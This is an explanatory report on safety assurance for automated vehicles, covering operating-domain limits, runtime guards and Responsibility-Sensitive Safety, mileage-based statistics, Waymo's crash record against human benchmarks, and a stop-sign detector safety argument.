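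In Phoenix, Waymo cars did not detect that they were leaving their permitted conditions, so no fallback could begin. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events on 11 and 19 April in which the cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into planned freeway construction zones. Another version of the filing (NHTSA, 2026) describes a software remedy that keeps cars out of construction zones and detects when a car is already inside one.

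Some conditions are hard for any car to sense. A camera can detect the surface of a flood but not its depth, and ice may lie under fresh snow. ISO asks engineers to define each condition so that the car can detect whether it is still within limits. They cannot do this directly for flood depth or ice hidden by snow.

One option is to replace an operating limit that the car cannot check with one that the car or its operator can. Waymo could not quickly enable its cars to measure the depth of standing water, so it restricted them at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA (2026) lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy. Such restrictions also keep cars off many roads that turn out to be dry.

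Waymo narrowed its domain again in November, when California banned its cars from freeways and the company paused freeway driving across the United States. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A further recall covered closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Removing freeways from the domain deals with the closed lanes but does little for hand-directed junctions, which can appear on any city street when the traffic lights fail.

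### Unfamiliar inputs inside the domain

A car can be inside its operating domain and still receive an image unlike those its network learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for detecting such inputs and illustrates the problem with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may have included too few images of that sign for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn another European sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A monitor that checks only the domain would let the car drive on in both European cases.

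Inputs also change after release. A camera may blur, its mounting may loosen, or the weather may be worse than the designers expected. Statisticians call one form of this "covariate shift", in which p(x), the probability of meeting each kind of image x, changes while p(y|x), the probability that y is the correct label for that image, stays the same. For example, engineers may train a detector on daytime images and then use it at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian", but the network now receives mostly dark images.

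A simple detector of unfamiliar inputs compares the network's internal representation of a new image with its representations of the training images, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. This can catch a rare sign, but it is less likely to catch a sign that was in the training data and that the network failed to learn, because the sign's representation may be close to those of the training images. The detector can also raise an alarm for an unfamiliar image that the network handles correctly.

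False alarms limit how the car can respond to the detector. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, and a taxi that pulled over for each would be useless. Engineers could require ten flagged images in a row before the car responds, but that takes a second, and a car at 72 km/h travels 20 metres in that time.

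Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a Bayesian network, a diagram that links variables by probabilities, to combine the measured conditions, the quality of the training data and the robustness of the model. While the car operates, the network estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly, rather than giving a yes or no, and how uncertain that estimate is. The car could slow down in fog as the estimated likelihood falls, before any single image looks strange. The estimate can be no better than the probabilities that engineers supplied.

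### A controller and a checker

The car also needs limits on what it does in the places it is allowed to drive. A common design pairs a complex learned controller with a simpler runtime monitor. The controller proposes an action, such as moving into a gap in the next lane. The monitor checks the action against explicit rules and, if the action breaks one, substitutes a safe action.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a design in which a monitor, called a guard, stands between the learned controller and the machine. If the guard is conventional software, engineers can write its requirements, trace them to the code and test them as they would for an airbag. They then need to trust the learned controller much less.

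A clear example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment measures its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the aircraft crosses the boundary. Neither depends on the neural network that flies the aircraft. The safety argument therefore holds however the network behaves, provided the navigation equipment measures position correctly and the guidance system can turn the aircraft round in time.

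Checking a car's position against a map protects it much less, because most of what it could hit is moving, so its guard needs rules about other vehicles.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the best-known set of such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. A car surrounded by others cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it, so the rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They express common sense mathematically. For example, a driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, and should take care where visibility is limited.

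The rule for following another car on a straight lane gives the smallest safe gap:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

The symbols have these meanings:

- d is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the response time, which passes before the rear car starts to brake.
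- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- b_r is the braking that the rear car will at least achieve afterwards.
- b_f is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, assuming it is speeding up. The third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

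Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, which is 72 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the highest acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car can brake at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.4 metres

If the learned controller proposes closing the gap to 30 metres, the guard rejects it. If the gap becomes unsafe anyway, for instance because another driver cuts in, the car must stop accelerating within the response time and then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. When several cars are nearby, the guard calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest.

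Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which follows this rule never hits the one in front. The gap must shrink to the unsafe distance before a collision can happen, and that distance is defined so that a car responding correctly at that point still has room to stop. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

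The proof holds only under its assumptions. Suppose a wet road cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s². The third term grows to 73.5 metres, and the safe gap to 58.75 metres. If nobody updates the car's braking figure, it will still keep a gap of 40.4 metres, and its guard will report that gap as safe. If the front car then makes an emergency stop in the worst case that the formula allows for, the rear car will hit it at 10.5 m/s (about 38 km/h).

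The proof also fails if the front car brakes harder than expected. If it braked at 10 m/s² on a dry road, the required gap would be 45.4 metres, 5 metres more than the rear car has kept. Wet weather may reduce the front car's braking too. If it could brake at only 6 m/s², a gap of about 50 metres would be enough, but the rear car cannot inspect the front car's tyres to confirm this.

Engineers could assume the worst about the front car. If b_f is infinite, the last term disappears, as though the car ahead could stop dead, and the dry-road gap grows to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally, and other drivers would keep pulling into the gap. They want regulators to fix reasonable values, which could differ for wet, icy or snowy roads. The values therefore contain a judgement about how much risk to accept in return for usable roads. (Engineers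 face a similar choice when they set protective distances between robots and people.)

### What the checker can see

The formula requires the other car's distance and speed. In a driverless car, these values often come from learned perception, even though engineers added the guard so that they would not have to trust that component. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that checking an action against a faulty picture of the road achieves nothing. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits her.

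On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then classified her as a vehicle, "other", a vehicle again, a bicycle, unknown and a bicycle again. It combined its sensors by a priority scheme that kept switching between these classifications, and it never worked out a steady path for her. Even a perfect rule about safe distances would have had no reliable trajectory to use. Bloomfield and Rushby call this method of combining sensors particularly poor and note that developers now use better ones, but say nobody knows how to assure those either.

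A guard can avoid learned perception by using a simpler method, such as conventional software that detects an obstacle ahead and brakes, but this gives crude protection. A US study sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and only some of them involved running into something ahead. The American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking systems help somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby also give the opposing view that the cause hardly matters in the last second before a crash, because the car can only brake or swerve.

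Another approach is to use diverse sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye want at least two independent subsystems to detect every object, for example one using cameras and the other radar. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it naive to multiply the two failure rates as if the failures were independent. Engineers have no feasible way to confirm independence by testing, and some scenes are hard for every sensor and network. Bloomfield and Rushby still accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones. They disagree with Mobileye about whether anyone can quantify the benefit, and on that point they seem right.

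One proposal is to borrow a layered design from nuclear power stations, where a limiting system intervenes before the plant needs its emergency shutdown. In a car, a second learned system could monitor the first and correct most of its errors gently, with simple emergency braking as a last resort. The second system needs its own perception to be of much use, because otherwise it will miss the same things as the first. But two separate perception systems will sometimes disagree, and each disagreement may cause a false alarm.

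Engineers can also add margins for measurement error. If a radar may overstate distances by up to 5%, the guard can require a reading of 42.4 metres when the actual distance must be at least 40.4. These margins don't help if the system fails to detect a pedestrian at all.

A narrower domain can remove the need for difficult perception. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus that runs on its own track instead of sharing the road. It would no longer need to tell pedestrians from cyclists, so a conventional guard might be enough. But the operator would lose much of the flexibility that made a driverless bus attractive.

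### When stopping is dangerous

Fallbacks and guards usually brake the car, but a stationary car is not always safe. A nuclear plant can shut down in place, although even that is disruptive and can need expert help. But a taxi that stops in the fast lane of a motorway becomes an obstacle for drivers approaching at 110 km/h. A guard that brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle creates the same hazard as an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle.

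Stopping can also endanger people who are not on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents, reported by the City of San Francisco, in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when the city's streets flooded (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). The complaint in April had been that a Waymo car slowed for a flood but did not stop. A rule to stop at every flood would have prevented the April event, but it could leave a line of stationary taxis on a road that fire engines need.

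A degraded mode can help here, because a car that has lost one sensor may still be able to drive slowly to a side street. Good forecasts give it more time to get there. Engineers can also define the domain so that the car uses only roads where it can reach a place to stop within, say, 30 seconds. Under that rule, a busy city street with parking bays could be inside the domain and a long motorway bridge outside it, even though the bridge has no pedestrians. These measures don't make stopping safe in every case, so engineers need to analyse the fallback itself as a possible source of hazards.

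### Models of causes

One weakness of both the domain and the distance rule is that they use conditions such as "rain" as labels, without representing how rain makes driving dangerous. When a shower ends, the rainfall drops to zero and the imaginary robotaxi's domain permits 70 km/h again, but the road is still wet and the car may still brake at only 3 m/s².

A causal model would represent how rain affects both braking and detection. Rain wets the road, which reduces grip and lengthens the braking distance. Separately, it puts drops on the camera lens, which makes the detector more likely to miss people. Such a model helps when a sensor cannot measure an important condition directly, because the car can estimate the condition from causes and effects that it can measure. For example, the car could estimate grip from recent rainfall, temperature and the behaviour of its own wheels, and use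 the estimate in the distance formula.

Many AI systems already build internal models that predict how a scene will develop. For safety-critical use, the University of York adds requirements covering assumptions, uncertainty, causal reasoning, operating boundaries and assurance evidence. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes a formal version of these models that people can read and machines can verify. The formal model describes conditions in the environment and inside the system, and combines fixed constraints, probabilities and causal links to define when the system can operate safely. Engineers could then trace a hazard through the model to the requirement that should prevent it.

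This proposal is supported by an illustration, but evidence from systems in service would be far more persuasive. It also relies on people to identify the right links. A car whose model connects rain to grip but leaves out blocked drains would handle a wet road correctly and still drive into a flooded underpass.

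## How much driving shows that a vehicle is safe enough?

Operating limits and monitors restrict what a car may do, but engineers still have to show how often it causes harm within those limits. The most direct evidence is a long driving record. A fleet can drive enough in a few months to show how often its cars have minor collisions, but deaths are so rare that measuring their rate may take a test fleet decades. Developers therefore look for ways to draw conclusions from fewer miles.

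### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has collisions at an average rate of r per mile, and that each collision happens independently of the others. The number of collisions in d miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is

P(no collisions) = e^(−rd)

Engineers want to show that r is below some limit λ. If the true rate were λ or higher, the car would get through d miles without a collision with probability at most e^(−λd). They choose d so that this probability is no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence they want:

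e^(−λd) ≤ 1 − C, which gives d ≥ −ln(1 − C) / λ

To show with 95% confidence that its collision rate is no more than λ per mile, a car must drive about 3/λ miles without a collision, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) derives the same rule for fatal accidents. A car over the limit would pass this test at most one time in 20. The probability that a car which passes is safe can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what engineers knew about the car beforehand.

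If the limit is one collision per 3.85 million km, the car must drive 2.996 × 3.85 million km, or about 11.5 million km, without a collision. *Driving to Safety* (2016), from the US research institute RAND Corporation, uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. By the same rule, the car must drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover that in about 12.5 years.

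The higher the death rate for human drivers, the fewer miles are needed to show that a vehicle is safer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, about 224 million miles would be enough.

Many cars that are safer than a human driver would also fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car as dangerous as a human driver has a 5% chance of passing, a car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and a car ten times as safe has only a 74% chance. Engineers can plan a test that allows one death, but it takes about 435 million miles.

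The simplest way to shorten any of these tests is to accept less confidence, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out. The required distance falls from 4.6/λ at 99% confidence to 1/λ at 63%. But at 63%, a car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass more than one time in three.

### Why the real distance is longer

Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes far more driving than the zero-failure rule suggests. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reports RAND's estimate that showing a 20% improvement in the death rate with 95% confidence would take 11 billion miles. RAND's fleet of 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive that far. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the safer car about 96. Chance alone moves a count of 120 up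 or down by about 11, so a gap of 24 is barely large enough to be convincing.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reach a lower figure, 30 million miles, for showing that a car is as safe as a human driver. Their figure is lower partly because they assume about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, which at 30 mph is roughly three times RAND's death rate. But they consider matching human drivers too modest a target, and showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take 30 billion miles.

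These calculations assume that the car stays the same throughout the test. Waymo's total grew from about 220 million driverless miles at the end of March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) to 271 million at the end of June, or roughly 4 million miles a week. At that pace, one version of the software would have to run unchanged for well over a year to complete 275 million miles, and developers release updates much sooner. Engineers will never finish if they restart the count after each release, but if they keep counting, they assume that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which is part of what they wanted to show.

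The roads in the test also have to resemble the roads in service. Suppose a car crashes once per million miles on quiet streets and 11 times per million miles in a busy city centre. A test fleet that drives 90% of its miles on quiet streets will record two crashes per million miles. If the car then carries paying passengers and drives half its miles in the centre, the rate will be six, even though the car has not changed. Wiesbrock would correct for this by weighting the result for each condition by how common that condition is in service. This works only if the fleet has driven enough in every condition to produce a result for each.

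In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025), Werling, Faller and colleagues at BMW and its partners argue that a company that builds a car first and then tries to prove its safety by driving will need a large fleet and many years. They call this problem the "Approval Trap". Every alternative replaces some of the driving with an assumption.

### Near misses

Cars have near misses much more often than they crash, so engineers can measure the rate of near misses over a shorter distance. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) lists near-collision measures among the methods proposed for reducing road tests. Statisticians can use extreme value theory to estimate the crash rate from near misses. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

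For driving, engineers might record the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. They keep the encounters in which it fell below a threshold, say one second, and note how far below the threshold it fell. Far enough into the tail, these amounts approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(the fall exceeds y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

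Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. A collision is a fall of the full second, so y = 1.

Suppose a fleet has 100 such encounters in a million km, and σ is 0.15 seconds. If ξ is −0.1, the formula predicts one collision in about 590 million km. If ξ is +0.1, it predicts one in about 1.7 million km. One hundred encounters are too few to distinguish reliably between these values of ξ, so the same near misses could come from a very safe car or a very dangerous one. More encounters narrow the range, but the engineers are still extrapolating beyond what they have observed.

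They also assume that crashes develop the same way as near misses. That is plausible for late braking, where a slightly later reaction turns a close call into a collision. It is much less plausible when the car never detects a pedestrian, because then it won't brake at all. A thousand records of late braking are little help in estimating how often that happens.

Waymo uses minor events less mathematically. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company looks for low-severity contacts that could have injured someone in slightly different circumstances. This helps engineers find dangerous situations, but it doesn't give them a death rate.

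### Simulation

In a simulator, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without endangering anyone. They can then estimate the crash rate by adding up the contributions of different scenarios:

crash rate = sum over all scenarios of (occurrences per mile) × (probability of a crash in that scenario)

Simulation can supply the second factor, but the first has to come from real roads. The sum also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of.

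An estimate from simulation is credible only if the simulated sensors fail in the same conditions as real ones and the simulated people behave like real people. Engineers can check this by recreating a recorded drive in the simulator and comparing the results. But they have few recordings of the rare, severe events they most want to simulate, so their checks are weakest for those events.

Waymo has used simulation to fill two gaps in its road data. When test drivers took over from the software, engineers simulated what would have happened if they hadn't. Without these simulations, the drivers' skill would have made the software look better than it was. Favaro and colleagues report that the company's 2020 data, covering more than six million miles, contained 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing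 the human drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

The Chandler result is good evidence that the software avoids some deadly human mistakes. But every crash in the sample involved human drivers, so the sample cannot include crashes that only an automated car would cause. For example, a car that brakes for a nonexistent obstacle on a fast road might still do perfectly in every Chandler reconstruction.

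### Prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a vehicle's safety before a road test, such as from track tests, simulations or millions of miles driven with an earlier version of the software. They can use Bayesian statistics to express this knowledge as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown crash rate, and update it as the car drives.

*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* uses a Gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. After n events in d miles, the updated distribution is another Gamma distribution with parameters α + n and β + d. If α is 1 and the car has no events, the probability that its rate exceeds λ is

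P(r > λ) = e^(−λ(β + d))

This is the zero-failure formula with β added to the distance, so the prior has the same effect as β miles of driving without an event. If engineers can justify a prior equivalent to 200 million miles, they need to drive only 75 million more to reach RAND's 275 million.

If the 200 million miles come from the previous software version, engineers who count them in full are assuming that the two versions are equally safe. They could instead count each old mile as half a mile, for a credit of 100 million, but they would have to choose that discount by judgement. A critic who gives the old miles no credit will still want the full 275 million. The method helps by making this disagreement visible, but it can't settle it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) examines a similar choice that insurers face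 when a fleet moves into conditions where it has little history.

### Redundancy

Testing a car's sensors separately reduces the test driving needed the most. Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They illustrate the reduction with a car that has a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distances with laser light). The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three sensors detect her.

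In their example, engineers collect 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, in which the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. To allow for the limited sample, they estimate the failure probabilities as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the same person. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of that is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

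or about one encounter in 90,000. Engineers who treated the car as a single unit would need about 100,000 successful stops to arrive at the same estimate. Separate testing therefore cuts the data by a factor of about 100. Werling and colleagues chose the numbers for clarity, so the factor is an illustration and not a measurement from BMW's car.

The factor depends on independence. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 the sun is low and spray from a lorry hides the pedestrian from all three sensors. The car now fails with a probability of about

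0.0001 + 0.000011 = 0.000111

which is ten times the calculated risk. The engineers would probably not notice, since there is a 90% chance that their 1,000 encounters contain no such case. By the zero-failure rule, 1,000 encounters without a joint failure show only that joint failures occur in fewer than about 3 in 1,000. To show that they occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000, the engineers would need 300,000 encounters, and the saving would be gone.

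They can recover much of it, but only for shared causes that somebody has identified. Suppose low sun with spray occurs in one encounter in 1,000. The engineers can then test in those conditions, and 300 encounters without a joint failure would show that the sensors fail together in less than 1% of such encounters. Multiplying that by one in 1,000 gives the required 1 in 100,000.

Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, reasoning that the three sensors work on different physical principles. Their framework has a separate step for dependent performance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes a beta-binomial statistical model that allows for sensors failing together, but engineers still need data on joint failures to set its parameters. Bloomfield and Rushby's doubt about confirming independence therefore applies to the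 BMW example too.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the most evidence from driverless service. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo researchers led by Kusano and Scanlon, covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. The crash data come from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the mileage comes from Waymo. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and state mileage figures for the same places, vehicle types and road types.

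Compared with human drivers, the vehicles had statistically significant reductions in crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Those causing injury were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent than among human drivers.

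Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
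| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages. The ranges include chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers. Critics who compare Waymo's figure with national crashes per mile therefore make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

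Under-reporting is harder to correct. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even small scrapes. Favaro and colleagues call the result a "credibility paradox". Waymo has plenty of minor crashes to compare, but the human data on them are poor. The human data are good for severe crashes, which Waymo has had few of. Injury crashes are a compromise between the two.

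Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to account for the missing 32%. Without that correction, Waymo would show about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark instead of 82%, a difference of about 510 crashes instead of 841. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, but "at least" is wrong because the number is an estimate that depends on the correction. The benefit doesn't depend on the correction, because Waymo finds the same 82% reduction in airbag deployments without it.

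Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims for Waymo's vehicles with those for human drivers in the same postcodes. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that a larger study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so having newer vehicles explains little of Waymo's advantage.

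### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries 81% below. Collision Repair Mag gives the underlying counts as 64 Waymo crashes in almost 50 million miles and 900,509 human crashes in about 222 billion. With 64 Waymo crashes, chance alone gives the 68% figure a range of roughly 60% to 76%. This range doesn't include the uncertainty from the researchers' judgement about which crashes to keep.

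Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo's cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin figure is close to meaningless.

Critics have raised several objections to such comparisons, including that Waymo's cars often travel empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The equal reductions in injuries and airbag deployments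 make this reply fairly convincing.

Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that empty driving also adds traffic. Even if every mile with a passenger required a second mile without one, Waymo would have about 36% as many injury crashes per passenger trip as someone driving the same distance. Streetsblog USA also complains about cars that block ambulances, stop in bike lanes or pass school buses. These cars can endanger people without hitting anything, and the crash comparison leaves out those dangers.

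Another objection is to using the average human driver as the benchmark, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) notes that the comparison may not show how Waymo compares with an attentive, sober driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers travel. Both points are reasonable, but they don't resolve the objection. More mileage won't resolve it either, because which driver a robotaxi ought to match depends on how much risk is acceptable.

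TechSpot also reports that Waymo's crashes were more likely than human drivers' crashes to have happened in the dark. This may be only because Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night. Without mileage by time of day, researchers can't tell.

### Deaths, other companies and new cities

Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died, and Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately. Its miles also combine many versions of the software, and the death rate RAND used covers freeways and country roads that the published comparison excludes. Waymo has had about three crashes in the category of serious injury or death, which is strong evidence about serious harm but weak evidence about deaths alone.

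Waymo defends combining data from different software versions on the grounds that smaller groups would contain too few crashes to analyse and that recent miles make up most of the total. This is a fair way to measure the fleet's overall effect, but it would not reveal a bad update quickly, since a month of worse driving would hardly change an average over 271 million miles. Waymo treats the comparison as a check after release and uses separate criteria to decide whether new software may go on the road.

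Waymo's results do not carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless fleets in San Francisco, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* credits the comparison to Chen and Shladover. Waymo had about 14 crashes of any kind per million miles, which was below the human benchmark. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had about 59 under one permit and 64 under another, well above the benchmark. The samples were small, at about one million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

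For most other operators, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies. The mix can show whether a larger share of crashes happens at junctions, but not how often a fleet crashes.

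The problem of unrepresentative roads recurs when a company expands to new places. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five areas, but the company already serves more than ten cities and is preparing to drive without staff on board in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It is also testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Good results in five different areas make good results in San Diego more likely. Denver is a larger step because it gets regular snow, and Waymo says the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall. Waymo's comparison and IIHS's both leave out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Even a very good surface-street record could not have shown that Waymo's cars would drive into closed freeway construction zones.

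## How is a safety argument built for a learned component?

A company has to decide whether a detector may go on the road long before its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, so its engineers can only argue from how they built and tested the detector. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example of such an argument for a network that finds stop signs in camera images. The British standards body BSI published it to demonstrate ISO/PAS 8800. Stop signs are easier to detect than pedestrians because regulations fix their shape, colour and wording, so weaknesses in this argument would probably be worse in an argument about detecting pedestrians.

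### A stop-sign detector from hazard to argument

The work begins with the whole vehicle. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic, and other drivers may run into a car that stops for a sign that isn't there. Following ISO 26262, engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable and compare this with the number of signs the car will meet over that distance. The camera records each sign in many frames, so they also consider the frame rate, how many detections the car's decision software needs before it acts, and the car's braking distance on a bad road. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

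- When a stop sign on the car's path is within 80 metres, the detector must find it in 95% of frames.
- Where there is no stop sign, the detector must report none in more than 99% of frames.
- The detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement's 1% error rate still allows 360 false stop signs an hour at ten frames a second, so the decision software has to ignore detections that last only a frame or two.

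Developers usually score detectors by other measures, so Hawkins translates the requirements into one of them, mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines recall (the share of real signs the detector finds), precision (the share of its reports that are right) and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. The detector must score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

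Hawkins notes that engineers must justify this threshold against all three original requirements, which may be hard. Average precision for one kind of sign is the area under a curve of precision against recall. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, scores 0.90 but falls short of the 95% target. Engineers would do better to keep a separate limit on missed signs.

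The next requirements concern the data. The images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show only signs used on UK roads. Each box must enclose the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it. Every kind of sign needs the same number of samples, and the samples must cover every viable combination of the listed conditions.

Hawkins checks these requirements against about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, all from German roads. The camera was a different model but had the same resolution and comparable performance. The developers remove signs that the UK doesn't use, merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed limits. Heavy rain is too rare in the images, so they add artificial samples. They use simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare.

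Removing German signs still leaves images of roads that aren't British, because the requirement covers only the signs. Drivers in the UK keep to the left, so a roadside sign there usually appears on the other side of the image. The requirement to include every combination of conditions is also hard to meet. The listed grades of weather, light, obscuration and damage give 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 kinds of sign. Even if only a quarter of those can occur, the dataset has fewer than three images for each.

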